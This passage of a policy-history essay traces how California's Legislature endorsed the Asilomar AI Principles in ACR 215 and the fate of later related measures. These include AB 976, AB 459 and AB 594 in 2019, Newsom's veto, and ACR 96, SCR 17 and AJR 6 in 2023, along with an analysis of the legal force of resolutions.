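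Principle 22 is the strictest of the five. It covers systems designed to keep improving or copying themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". It requires "strict" safety measures whatever the expected impact, which leaves skeptics less room to argue for weak measures than principle 21 does. But because it applies only to systems "designed" to do this, a system that began to copy itself unexpectedly would fall outside the literal text. It is also unclear whether a company that uses one AI model to help build the next has designed a system that improves itself.

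Principle 23 permits superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle does not specify who would judge whether a project meets these conditions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists more than a dozen posts that discuss the principles, but none is specifically about principle 22 or 23. In a 2025 open letter, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. The text that California endorsed has no such prohibition.

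### The two resolving clauses

The first resolving clause contains the whole commitment. In it, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for "related public policy". The reference to public policy goes beyond FLI's introduction to the list, which mentions only AI's development, so the Legislature was recommending the principles to itself as well as to developers. FLI repeated the phrase in its August 2018 announcement.

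ACR 215 expresses support for the Asilomar principles but does not commit the Legislature to any bill, hearing or report, which makes it a weak commitment even for a resolution. In *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), the Legislature endorsed the principles in the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and committed itself to "examining and implementing" them in legislation. That resolution is not binding either, but voters could later hold legislators to its promise.

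The second resolving clause is the usual instruction to the chief clerk to send copies to the author. This is the only task ACR 215 gives anyone. The resolution creates no agency, sets no deadline, and provides no money.

The 2017–18 legislative session that adopted ACR 215 ended under the state constitution on November 30, 2018, twelve weeks after the resolution was filed. The resolution has no expiry date, but later members can vote for something that contradicts it without repealing it first.

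### Its legal force

Under the California Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California, Article IV* (2017), the Legislature "may make no law except by statute", and it can enact a statute only by bill. Each house must normally read a bill by title on three separate days and pass it by a recorded roll call. A concurrent resolution needs only one formal reading in each house under the 2009–10 joint rules. The Assembly almost certainly passed ACR 215 by voice vote, which it could not have done with a bill.

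The California Supreme Court explained the distinction between statutes and resolutions in *American Federation of Labor v. Eu* (1984). Campaigners had gathered enough signatures for a ballot initiative that would have required the Legislature to ask Congress for a convention to add a balanced-budget requirement to the US Constitution. Legislators would have lost their pay if they didn't comply. The court kept the initiative off the ballot, partly because California's voters can use initiatives only to enact statutes and constitutional amendments, and this one centered on a resolution. A statute "declares law", the court wrote, while resolutions serve, among other things, to express the views of the body that adopts them.

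The judges quoted a legal treatise describing laws as measures that apply to everyone in society and that the executive must enforce and the courts must uphold. ACR 215 meets none of these criteria because it imposes no requirements on the public for officials to enforce or courts to uphold.

Courts have also held that a measure's substance matters more than its label. In a 1915 case, the city council of Richmond, California, had passed what it called a resolution, accepting land and money on the condition that it build a city hall on the site. The court treated the measure as an exercise of lawmaking power because it fixed the site and committed public funds. ACR 215 makes no such decision and commits no funds, so it would count as a statement of opinion whatever its title.

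Some concurrent resolutions do have real effects, such as those that adopt the joint rules. The constitution also lets the Legislature regulate its closed meetings by concurrent resolution or by statute, and if the two conflict, the later one prevails. But these powers concern the Legislature's own business and would not have allowed it to regulate AI companies by resolution, even if Kiley had written the principles as commands.

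The Legislature can properly spend time on measures that have no legal force. SCOCAblog's *Advisory Measures and the Legislature's Power to Investigate* explains that the California Supreme Court has allowed the Legislature to put advisory questions to voters because the Legislature has the power to investigate public opinion before it acts.

### Whether the "State of California" endorsed the principles

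In the resolution, "the Legislature," one of the state's three branches of government, expresses support for the principles. The Future of Life Institute credited the endorsement to the "State of California," a phrase that appears in the resolution only once, as part of the Assembly's full name. The resolution gave state agencies no instructions, and voters did not vote on it.

ACR 215 endorsed the principles but did not make them law. In October 2018, a state agency could have bought an AI system that nobody could explain, contrary to the spirit of principle 7, without breaking any rule in the resolution. A governor could also have publicly rejected the principles without breaking the law.

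### Principle 21 compared with the bot-disclosure law

Suppose that a company in San Francisco was training a large AI model in September 2018 and wanted to comply with principle 21. It would first have to estimate the expected impact of the risks. Patrick Lin, in his interview with Conn, used 0.000001 percent as an example of a tiny probability of global catastrophe. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2018, so if the catastrophe killed everyone, the calculation would be:

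7,600,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 76 expected deaths

If the company's engineers put the probability at 1 percent, the result would be 76 million deaths. The earlier figure is similar to the toll of a plane crash and this one to that of the Second World War, and in 2018 there was no agreed method for choosing between them. Lin also worried that a large enough possible harm can "break the math" and make even a very remote risk seem to outweigh everything else. He thought it unclear whether "commensurate" should refer to the probability, the damage or the two combined.

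The company would then have to decide what planning and mitigation to undertake. The principle does not require a written plan, a test, an outside review or a report. If the company did nothing, no official could fine it and no one could sue it for ignoring ACR 215. Other laws, such as those on negligence, applied as before.

The same Legislature also passed Senate Bill 1001, Robert Hertzberg's bill on bots, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on September 28, 2018. From July 2019, the law made it illegal to use a bot to deceive people in California online by hiding that it was a bot, if the aim was to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone running a bot could avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing what it was.

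SB 1001 is a modest law. Prosecutors have to prove an intent to mislead, and the law sets no penalty of its own, though they can seek civil penalties for unlawful business practices under California's unfair competition law. Even so, a person running a bot to sell vitamins could read it and know what to do. Principle 21 gave no such guidance to a company training a large model, although the potential harm was far greater.

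### Whether principles this vague are useful

Many researchers agreed with the principles but doubted that they could guide anyone's actions. Lin said that principle 21 "sounds great in 'principle'" but that somebody needed to work it out. Weld asked about the arms race principle, "So what force does the principle have?" Their complaint also applies outside the longer-term section. Principle 6 calls for safety without specifying how safe a system must be, and principle 13 forbids "unreasonable" limits on liberty without defining the term.

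Vagueness also gives power to whoever interprets the text, as Hibbard had warned. The Legislature could have eased this problem by explaining how it understood the principles, but ACR 215 contains no definitions or commentary.

Defenders of such principles reply that a shared statement of values can come first and rules later. Lin himself made a version of this argument about corporate races, telling Conn that people will not cooperate until they have a common culture, and that AI researchers lacked one because they came from so many fields. Selman thought the main value of the arms race principle was that it could start a discussion within society and between countries. FLI's Jessica Cussins had hoped California's endorsement would do something similar.

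Gabriel argues that because people hold many different beliefs about value, principles for aligning AI should treat people fairly and win wide support. On this view, wide support is part of what makes a principle legitimate. The Asilomar principles had wide support among the conference's attendees, but attendance was by invitation only, which is a weakness if fairness also depends on who takes part.

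FLI did not claim that the principles were enforceable, and Lin and Weld accepted the goals but wanted to know how anyone would carry them out. The two sides mainly disagree about whether endorsing broad principles makes specific rules more likely or lets legislators feel that they have already acted.

In the balanced-budget case, the Supreme Court of California noted that statutes commonly include a declaration of policy to guide how officials carry out the rest of the law. If Kiley had put the Asilomar principles at the front of a bill, they could have shaped how the duties that followed were interpreted. ACR 215 contains no such duties, so later legislation would have to create them.

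## Attempts in 2019 to turn the endorsement into law

In February 2019, five months after the Secretary of State filed ACR 215, members of the Assembly introduced three bills that could have given the endorsement practical effect. AB 976 proposed an advisory commission on AI. AB 459 would have had that commission recommend standards for the state's own use of AI. AB 594 began as a placeholder, but in March it became a proposal to write all 23 Asilomar principles into California's statutes. None of the three became law. AB 594 reached the governor, but by then it no longer contained the principles.

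### The Little Hoover Commission's report

The bills followed a report by the state's oversight agency, the Little Hoover Commission. Four of its thirteen members are legislators, and both Assembly members on it that year, Chad Mayes and Bill Quirk, had signed ACR 215 as coauthors.

The Little Hoover Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2018) found that California's government was "underprepared to take the lead" on AI and that nobody in it was clearly in charge of the subject. The commission had surveyed 84 state agencies in July. Only 25 replied, and 80% of those said they did not use AI. The agencies that did not reply included at least one important user, the prison system, which was already using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime.

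The Little Hoover Commission made ten recommendations to the governor and the Legislature, including a cabinet-level adviser on AI, a chief AI officer in each state agency, retraining for workers, and a new AI commission with members from industry, government, nonprofits, unions and universities. The new commission would have developed demonstration projects for state services and spread the ones that worked, but it would not have written rules for AI companies. The Little Hoover Commission was wary of such rules and advised the state to learn more about AI "long before taking permanent and disruptive action".

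The Asilomar principles appear in three places in the report. A sidebar on ACR 215 prints six of them, including principle 23 on superintelligence. A review of what lawmakers had done about AI begins with ACR 215. In its recommendation on retraining, the commission wrote that sharing the benefits of AI broadly, as the principles advise, "is already state policy", and that training programs for state employees should therefore be an early priority.

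This last passage overstates the resolution, since ACR 215 did not require any agency to train anyone. Still, the commission cited the resolution as a reason to do something specific, which shows how an endorsement can be useful without being binding. The commission also seems to have learned of the principles through the resolution rather than through FLI, which is missing from the report's list of ten leading groups on AI.

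The commission's chapter on risks covers bias, privacy and facial recognition. The commission did not address the principles' concern with long-term risk, and it expected AI with general, smarter-than-human abilities to be "several decades away or more".

The report also warned of two obstacles that the 2019 bills would run into. In 2018 the Assembly Appropriations Committee had stopped a bill to create a commission on the future of work, and Governor Jerry Brown had vetoed another bill, on economic strategy, because he doubted that "an ongoing costly study and report" would add anything.

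### AB 976 and its advisory commission

Ed Chau, who had chaired the Assembly's first hearing on AI, introduced AB 976 on February 21, 2019, with the Republicans Kevin Kiley and Jay Obernolte as joint authors. The bill would have created the Artificial Intelligence in State Government Services Commission, with eight unpaid members. The governor would have appointed four and legislative leaders two, and the state's directors of technology and finance would have filled the other seats. The commission would have gathered public comments on how AI could improve state services, planned demonstration projects and reported by November 2020. Carrying out the commission's recommendations would have required another law.

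The staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 976* (2019) traces the proposal to the Little Hoover Commission's seventh recommendation. The bill drew much less on ACR 215. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 976* (2019) opens with seven findings about AI, several worded much like the Little Hoover report, and does not mention the resolution or Asilomar.

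FLI still supported the bill. When the privacy committee heard it on March 26, FLI and the Little Hoover Commission were the only registered supporters, and no one had registered opposition. FLI argued in its letter that the proposed commission would draw on California's "deep pool" of AI experts outside government, and that pilot projects would let the state catch unexpected harms before it used a system widely.

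FLI also wanted the bill to go further. It suggested that the Legislature might need to instruct the Department of Technology to adopt the commission's eventual recommendations, but the committee's staff thought it better to see the recommendations first. FLI also suggested that this commission, or one like it, should develop minimum standards for the state's use of AI. The passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted from the letter are all about government services, and none mentions superintelligence or extinction.

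No one voted against the bill. According to LegiScan's *CA AB976*, three Assembly committees approved it, the full Assembly passed it 78–0 on May 22, and a Senate committee approved it 16–0 on June 25. Amendments on July 1 made the public comment process annual, set an expiry date of January 2025 and required the commission to establish "guiding principles" for its plan. The amendments left the choice of principles to the commission, though the Asilomar list was an obvious candidate because the Legislature had called it a set of "guiding values" the year before.

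AB 976 then reached the Senate Appropriations Committee. Each house's appropriations committee puts bills above a certain cost in a "suspense file" and decides on all of them at a single hearing, usually without discussing its reasons. The Senate committee put AB 976 in the file on August 12. On August 30 it held the bill, keeping it in committee instead of sending it to the floor, and the bill went no further.

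### AB 459 and the minimum standards

Kiley's own bill, AB 459, followed most directly from his resolution. He told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill "builds on ACR 215" by making sure that the state used AI tools in a fair, secure, ethical and beneficial way. He also described the resolution as a first step in recognizing the importance of AI "within state government", a narrower account than he had given in 2018, when he expected AI to affect almost every area of policy.

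Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 459* (2019), the commission proposed in AB 976 would have had to recommend minimum standards by November 2020. The standards had to cover four areas:

- accountability, including human responsibility for AI tools, records of their use, explanations and a process for appeals
- safety and security, including tests of reliability and steps to limit misuse
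- the privacy of California residents
- monitoring of AI's effects across the state, including lost jobs, bias, inaccuracy and unforeseen consequences

FLI had listed the same four areas, in the same order and nearly the same words, in its letter on AB 976. FLI had written that standards should address such matters, and the committee's staff remarked of AB 459, "That is precisely what this bill does." The amendments that added the list to AB 459 are dated March 25, the day before the committee heard AB 976. Kiley's office may have taken the list from FLI, or FLI may have written its letter after seeing a draft of the bill. Either way, the two had very probably been in touch, and this is better evidence that they cooperated than anything published about the drafting of ACR 215. But the staff recorded the bill as Kiley's own idea rather than an outside group's, and a week after FLI's letter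 on AB 976 they had no letters on file for or against AB 459.

The standards overlap with several of the Asilomar principles, mainly those on safety, responsibility, explanations and privacy, but are more specific. In April, Kiley accepted a correction to the bill's appeals process, changing it to cover decisions "made by" AI tools instead of decisions "to use" them. A person wrongly refused a benefit by a state system would want to appeal the refusal rather than the agency's purchase of the software. None of the 23 principles provides for any appeals process. The bill also covered bias and discrimination, which the principles omit, but had no provision on catastrophic risk, superintelligence or self-improving systems.

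AB 459 would have taken effect only if AB 976 became law by January 1, 2020. The commission would then have had to write its recommendations, and the Legislature would have had to pass a third bill before any agency had to follow them. The Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review's *Mid-Session 2019 Legislative Summary* (2019) records that the Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 459. The bill formally died in February 2020.

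### The 23 principles in AB 594

Rudy Salas, a Democrat who had coauthored ACR 215, introduced AB 594 on February 14. The bill began as a placeholder, with a single operative sentence declaring an intent to pass an unspecified law about AI. Legislators often file such bills to meet a deadline and add the substance later.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019) gained its substantive provisions on March 19, when it was amended and titled the California Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020. The amended bill required the Department of Technology to appoint a chief AI officer by January 2021. It also created an eight-member Commission on Artificial Intelligence, separate from the one in AB 976, to draw up a policy framework for managing the use of AI.

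The principles were in the bill's chapter on the commission. A proposed section 8500.1 of the Government Code, which covers the organization of the state, defined the term "23 Asilomar AI Principles" and quoted them in full. The definition named FLI as the conference's organizer and gave the conference dates. Whoever drafted the bill must have used a source besides ACR 215, which doesn't mention FLI.

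AB 594's definition of the Asilomar principles mattered only where another provision used the term, which happened once. Section 8500.2 listed five subjects for the commission's framework. The first was establishing "an ethical framework informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles". The others were raising living standards and reducing suffering through AI, encouraging state agencies to plan for it, training students and workers, and limiting damage to the labor market. The commission had until January 2022 to report, and its report was to be "advisory only".

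So even this version would not have required a company to follow any of the principles. Under Principle 22, self-improving systems "must" be subject to strict controls, but the word appeared inside a definition and would not have bound anyone. "Informed by" was also a loose standard, because the commission could have met it by relying on the principles about privacy and shared prosperity and ignoring the five on longer-term issues. None of the commission's five subjects mentioned catastrophic risk.

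The March version would still have gone further than ACR 215 by legally requiring a public body to consider the principles and report by a set date. The body might have explained what terms like "commensurate" and "human values" meant for California. The principles would also have stayed in the code until a later law removed them.

Salas's statement on the bill, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 594* (2019), was about work. He cited a forecast that automation would eliminate 39 million American jobs by 2030 and a study in which a pathologist and an AI system together made fewer errors in identifying cancer cells than either did alone. He also complained that state agencies were adopting AI separately, with no overall plan. He did not mention Asilomar or present the bill as a sequel to the resolution.

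The committee's staff made the connection for him, noting that ACR 215 had endorsed the same list and concluding that the bill was "consistent with prior public policies supported by this Legislature". Supporters of a symbolic resolution hope for roughly this, since an earlier vote makes the next proposal look like a continuation. The connection probably made no difference to the result. The committee approved AB 594 by 11–0 on April 2. A week earlier, it had approved AB 976, which did not rely on the principles, by the same margin.

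The staff analysis quoted or paraphrased eight of the principles for the committee, all from the sections on research and on ethics and values. It did not mention the unusual part of the bill's list, which referred to existential risk and superintelligence.

The bill defined AI as technology that performs "cognitive functions commonly associated with human intelligence" or that simulates human behavior. The Little Hoover Commission's description also covered abilities "better than human". The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked, as a matter of drafting, whether the bill's definition was narrower and might limit what the new commission could study. If so, the bill would have listed a principle about superintelligence while leaving it unclear whether superintelligence counted as AI.

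FLI does not appear in the record of this hearing, and the staff had no letters of support or opposition on file, although this was the only one of the three bills that contained FLI's principles. FLI may not have had time to write, since the principles had been added just two weeks before, or it may have preferred to focus on AB 976.

The Assembly's labor committee approved the bill 7–0 on April 24. That vote and the one on April 2 are the only votes legislators ever took on a bill containing the principles.

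### Why the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the principles

On May 16 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved AB 594, but only with amendments that removed the whole chapter on the commission, and the principles with it. Only the section on the chief AI officer remained in the version that the California Legislature printed that day.

The amended text gives no reason for the change. Cost may have been a factor, since it is the usual concern of an appropriations committee and a new commission needs money for expenses and staff. But cost alone does not explain the change well, because the committee voted 18–0 on the same day to approve AB 976 without amendments, and that bill also created an advisory commission with eight unpaid members.

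Duplication is a better explanation. The privacy committee's staff had warned in April that legislators with AI bills that year should work together so that the state did not end up with several commissions doing the same job. At least four other AI bills were pending, including Ian Calderon's proposal for an AI working group. The appropriations committee had proposals for two similar commissions and kept the one that the Little Hoover Commission had recommended and that members of both parties had introduced.

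The Senate amended AB 976 on July 1, adding Salas as an author and Calderon as the principal coauthor. The amendments also required the commission to establish guiding principles, somewhat like the ethical framework in Salas's original bill. The authors appear to have been combining their proposals, although this is not stated in the amendments.

The principles more likely disappeared because they were attached to a commission that the committee did not want than because anyone was hostile to them. There is little evidence of hostility. Nobody had registered opposition to the bill in April. Five of the committee's eighteen members did not vote on it in May, but they cannot have been protesting against the list of principles, because the amended version before them no longer contained it. The committee could have saved the principles by moving the phrase about an ethical framework into AB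 976, but evidently nobody thought them important enough to insist on that.

The amendments left an error in the remaining section, which still gave AI "the same meaning as defined in Section 8500.1", one of the sections the committee had just deleted. The Assembly passed the bill in this form, 78–0, on May 23.

The path of these bills differed most from that of ACR 215 in the Appropriations Committees. The resolution had skipped fiscal review, but all three bills had to go through it. The Assembly's committee stopped AB 459 and removed the principles from AB 594, and the Senate's committee stopped AB 976. The policy committees had approved all three bills unanimously, which suggests that members who supported the goals were not prepared to pay much for them.

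### What remained of AB 594 in September

On August 30, at the end of the same process in which it held AB 976, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved AB 594 7–0 with another set of amendments. These made the chief AI officer optional but added a requirement that the Department of Technology adopt guidelines for the state's use of AI. The department would have to take into account the advice of the Future of Work Commission, which Governor Gavin Newsom had recently created by executive order.

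The table compares the March and May texts with the final text, which the California Legislature completed for the governor on September 10. The vote counts come from LegiScan's *Votes*.

| | March 19 | May 16 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | All 23, as a defined term | None | None |
| Commission on AI | Eight members, with a report due by January 2022 | None | None |
| AI officer | Required by January 2021 | Required by January 2021 | Optional |
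| Ethics | A framework "informed by" the principles | No provision | Guidelines by January 2021, including standards for ethical use |
| Workers | Officer advises the state workforce board; commission studies training and job losses | Officer advises the board | Guidelines include standards for using AI to benefit workers |
| Votes on this text | 11–0 and 7–0 in Assembly committees | 13–0 in Assembly committee; 78–0 on the Assembly floor; 15–0 in Senate committee | 7–0 in Senate committee; 39–0 on the Senate floor; 79–0 on the Assembly floor |

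The Senate passed the final text of AB 594 on September 6, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes on September 9. All three floor votes on the bill were unanimous, but they took place after the committee had removed the Asilomar principles, so neither house voted to make them law.

The final text returned to ethics in a small way by requiring the guidelines to include standards for "the ethical use of artificial intelligence to benefit the public good". The department could have used the Asilomar list, another list or none when it wrote those standards.

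### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on October 2 in a message to the Assembly (Newsom 2019). He agreed that new technologies would improve public services and the jobs of public employees. But he wrote that "legislation is not necessary to accomplish these goals" because the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating tools such as AI, and the Future of Work Commission was already examining how AI would affect work and the economy.

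The vetoed bill did not contain the principles, and Newsom did not mention them or ACR 215, so his veto was not a rejection of them. His message does not indicate what he would have done with the March version, although his argument about the Future of Work Commission would have applied even more strongly to a bill that created another commission.

The governor's reasoning was sound for the chief AI officer. By August the bill had made the position optional, and the department did not need a new law to create an optional position. The argument is weaker for the guidelines. The department could already write them, but the bill would have required it to finish them by January 2021, and that deadline was the only part of the final bill that the department could not have put in place itself. The Senate's amendments had made the veto easier to justify by turning the bill's main requirement into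 a permission.

In *AI Isn't Coming For Your State Government Job*, a commentary from the McGeorge School of Law in Sacramento that autumn, La Bella (2019) treated AB 594 as an attempt to protect civil servants whom AI might replace. He described how the officer's position had gone from mandatory to optional and summarized the governor's reasons, but did not mention Asilomar. He also made the original bill sound stronger than it was. He wrote that the officer would have worked to make sure displaced civil servants found new positions in state government, but the text only had the officer advise the workforce board on preparing and retraining workers.

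The Assembly removed the veto from its agenda on January 21, 2020, without voting on whether to override it. AB 594 had passed with no votes against it, and the same votes would have been enough for an override, but California's legislators very rarely override a governor, even on popular bills.

In the fall of 2020, the Department of Technology launched an AI Community of Practice, a forum for sharing knowledge about AI projects that was open to anyone interested. Techwire's *Oversight Group Offers Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* reported that the Little Hoover Commission later cited the forum in concluding that the state had "since made progress". This somewhat supports Newsom's view that the department could act without a new law, though the forum raised awareness rather than setting the guidelines that AB 594 would have required.

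### The AI resolution that passed in 2019

Ling Ling Chang, the Republican senator who had coauthored AB 459, had two AI measures of her own that year. SB 348 would have required the Department of Technology to write a strategic plan for AI in state government. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review.

Her other measure, the California Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 6* (2019), was more successful, clearing both houses by July 1. It urged the president and Congress to set up an AI advisory committee and adopt a comprehensive AI policy. One recital states that "standards should be established to inform the ethical principles" behind the development and use of AI. The resolution mentions neither the Asilomar principles nor ACR 215, although the Legislature had endorsed the 23 principles ten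 months earlier and a request for a federal policy would have been a natural place to recommend them. Like ACR 215, it was exempt from review by the fiscal committees.

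## The attempt to renew the endorsement in 2023

Legislators seem to have made little use of ACR 215 from 2020 to 2022. No California bill or state report from those years appears to have cited it, although a committee analysis may have mentioned it in passing. Legislators who worked on AI had other concerns. Ed Chau's AB 13 of 2021, for example, would have required companies that wanted to sell high-risk automated decision systems to the state to assess them for unequal effects on different groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Public contracts* (2021), an analysis of the bill, lists credit decisions, job screening and insurance eligibility among the uses of such systems. Legislators later replaced the bill's contents with a different measure.

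On June 12, 2023, Josh Hoover introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 96 (ACR 96) to renew the endorsement of the Asilomar principles. Hoover, a Republican elected to the Assembly in 2022, had previously been Kevin Kiley's chief of staff, so he probably knew the earlier resolution well. Kiley had since left for Congress.

AI had become much more prominent by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On May 30, two weeks before Hoover introduced his measure, the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

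### What Hoover changed

He changed very little. The text in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) has the same structure as Kiley's and the same statement of support.

The main difference is in the sixth recital, which gives the number of signatories. The 2018 version cited more than 1,200 of "the world's leading AI researchers". Hoover's version gives exact numbers, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia", and no longer describes the researchers as leading. The second number is probably FLI's count of everyone else who had signed, in which case "leaders" is too generous, as it was in 2018. Nearly 1,300 researchers had signed in the first year, but only about 500 more had signed since early 2018.

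The other recitals were out of date. ACR 96 still gave "learning games from scratch" as an example of recent progress and still predicted that AI would disrupt law and education "in the coming decades", although students were already using ChatGPT to write essays. It did not mention chatbots or the May statement.

Politically the measure was a renewal, but it did not mention ACR 215 either. A legislator who read only the resolution would not have learned that the Legislature had endorsed the same list five years earlier.

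### The committee analysis and the "existential threat"

ACR 96 went to the Assembly's privacy committee, as ACR 215 had. The committee's chair was now Jesse Gabriel, a Democrat who had coauthored the 2018 resolution. Committee staff called the two measures "virtually identical" in their analysis for the July 11 hearing. They acknowledged that the years since the Asilomar conference amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology but judged the principles to be as relevant as ever.

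The analysis shows how much the discussion of AI had changed since 2018. That year, the committee's staff treated the "robot apocalypse" as a subject for movies. In 2023, they listed "the end of the human race" among the concerns widely reported in the media, along with job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. They quoted the May statement in full and noted who had signed it.

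Yet they wrote that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. Principle 21, which they reprinted a page earlier, calls for planning and mitigation of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks".

The remark is defensible on a narrow reading. The May statement ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, whereas principle 21 calls only for efforts in proportion to a risk's expected impact, and the resolution's recitals do not mention extinction. But a legislator who skimmed the list and relied on the commentary would have concluded that the measure did not address extinction at all. The staff were also inconsistent, since elsewhere in the analysis they presented the principles as an alternative to a path that "could, some fear, ultimately lead to human extinction".

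They also wrote that the principles put people's well-being ahead of corporate profits and encourage uses of AI that benefit the environment, but none of the 23 principles mentions profits or the environment. The closest are the principles on sharing AI's benefits and wealth, and principle 23, under which superintelligence should not serve just "one state or organization". Hoover's own statement to the committee listed "fairness", which is not one of the principles. People can read their own concerns into a list this broad, and in 2023 those concerns included the power of technology companies.

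Hoover said in his statement that the measure would provide "a framework for public policy" and guidance for organizations that develop or use AI. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence. The staff gave more specific examples of where legislators might apply the principles: facial recognition, license plate readers, social media feeds and automated decision tools, all of which were already in use.

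The staff's strongest argument came from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the business model of social media companies. The staff quoted at length from the center, which pointed out that drug makers must show that a new drug is safe before they sell it and that technology companies face no such requirement. That is a reason to pass a law on testing, but ACR 96 could not create a testing requirement.

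No organization registered support or opposition. FLI had written to the committee in favor of AB 976 in 2019, but it had no letter on file for this measure, which endorsed its own principles. By then it was campaigning for a pause in training the largest models, and it may have seen little reason to work for an endorsement it already had.

### The Assembly's vote and the Senate's inaction

The committee voted 10–0 to approve ACR 96, with one member absent, and sent it to the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures that members approve together without debate. The Assembly adopted it 74–0 on August 14. LegiScan lists the other six members as absent.

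This result was clearer than the uncounted vote of 2018, but there was even less discussion. The 74 votes show only that nobody objected to ACR 96 strongly enough to have it removed from the list.

The list of authors was about as long as before. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) lists 70, including Hoover, and LegiScan counts 52 Democrats and 18 Republicans among them. As in 2018, the record has one entry for coauthor changes, dated the day of the floor vote.

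The measure reached the Senate on August 15 and went to the Rules Committee, which referred it to the Judiciary Committee on August 23. The Judiciary Committee never voted on it. The Legislature went into recess for the year three weeks after the referral, but the session continued in 2024, so the committee could have taken up the measure at any time that year.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, wrongly states in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) that California enacted the measure on November 30, 2024. The two-year session ended that day, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for the day prints a message in which the Senate returns ACR 96 "without further action". The error probably comes from reading this last entry in the measure's history as its adoption. LegiScan's *Legislative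 Research* correctly lists the measure as "Engrossed - Dead", meaning it passed one house and went no further.

### The resolution that did pass

On the day it approved ACR 96, the Assembly also adopted Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 (SCR 17), by Bill Dodd, a Democrat from Napa. SCR 17 had already passed the Senate, so it needed no further approval, and the Secretary of State filed it on August 23. The Senate sent ACR 96 to the Judiciary Committee the same day.

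Dodd's resolution endorsed the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The paper sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine.

SCR 17 drew attention mainly because of how Dodd's office wrote it. In January 2023, the office gave ChatGPT the White House's summary of the Blueprint and asked it to write a resolution supporting the Blueprint. According to Pleasanton Weekly's *AI drafts resolution for state legislature on use of artificial intelligence* (2023), the office called the result the first AI-drafted resolution in the United States. That can be true only of resolutions that passed, because Representative Ted Lieu had introduced a ChatGPT-written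 resolution in Congress a few days before Dodd introduced his.

For the hearing in June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked newer chatbots to do the same job. They printed the resolution from Google's Bard without comment, although its five principles, including "human-centered design", were not the Blueprint's.

The Blueprint covers less ground than the Asilomar principles but gives more detail. It applies only to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. The committee's staff explained that it would not cover Netflix's recommendations or ChatGPT when someone uses it to write a homework essay, but would cover ChatGPT when it helps a doctor make a diagnosis. Asilomar principle 6 says that systems should be "safe and secure", while the Blueprint says that developers should test systems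 before release, monitor them afterward, have them independently evaluated and be willing not to release a system that fails.

It also gives examples of harm. In one, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override it, so she went without pain relief. Under the Blueprint's fifth principle, she should have been able to reach a person who could quickly correct the mistake.

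The resolving clauses differ in a similar way. ACR 96 only expresses support, whereas SCR 17 commits the Legislature to "examining and implementing" the Blueprint's principles. But in the final text, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) reproduces, that commitment covers only the "use and deployment" of automated systems, while the Asilomar resolutions cover the "development" of AI. A company training a powerful, unreleased model would clearly fall within the scope of ACR 96 but mostly outside that of SCR 17.

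SCR 17's stronger promise was not much harder to make, because the resolution also had no legal force and skipped fiscal review. Bills that would have put similar ideas into law were less successful that year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 drew on the Blueprint to regulate automated decision tools, and Dodd's own SB 313 would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence. An appropriations committee had already held each bill by the time the Assembly committee heard SCR 17. Kiley's bill to build on ACR 215 was also held in appropriations, in 2019.

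### The call for a pause

A third resolution from 2023 also used the Asilomar principles. On May 4, Bill Essayli, a Republican, introduced Assembly Joint Resolution 6 (AJR 6), which urged the federal government to impose an immediate moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. (The number invites confusion with Ling Ling Chang's SJR 6 of 2019, which was also about AI, and with the SJR 6 of 2023. According to the California Target Book's *SJR 6* (2024), the latter concerned service members discharged under "Don't Ask, Don't Tell".)

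The text in CalMatters (2023) comes almost entirely from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that FLI published in March 2023, including all ten recitals, most of them nearly word for word. Essayli kept the letter's first person. One recital quotes OpenAI's view that at some point it may be important to get independent review before training new systems, and then continues, "We agree. That point is now." In AJR 6, "we" would have meant the California Legislature rather than the people who had signed the letter.

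Essayli did change whom the text addressed. FLI asked the AI laboratories to pause voluntarily and wanted governments to step in only if they did not, while AJR 6 appealed directly to the government. *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), his office's announcement of the measure, quoted him as calling for a pause in "AI development", but the resolution covered only the training of models beyond GPT-4.

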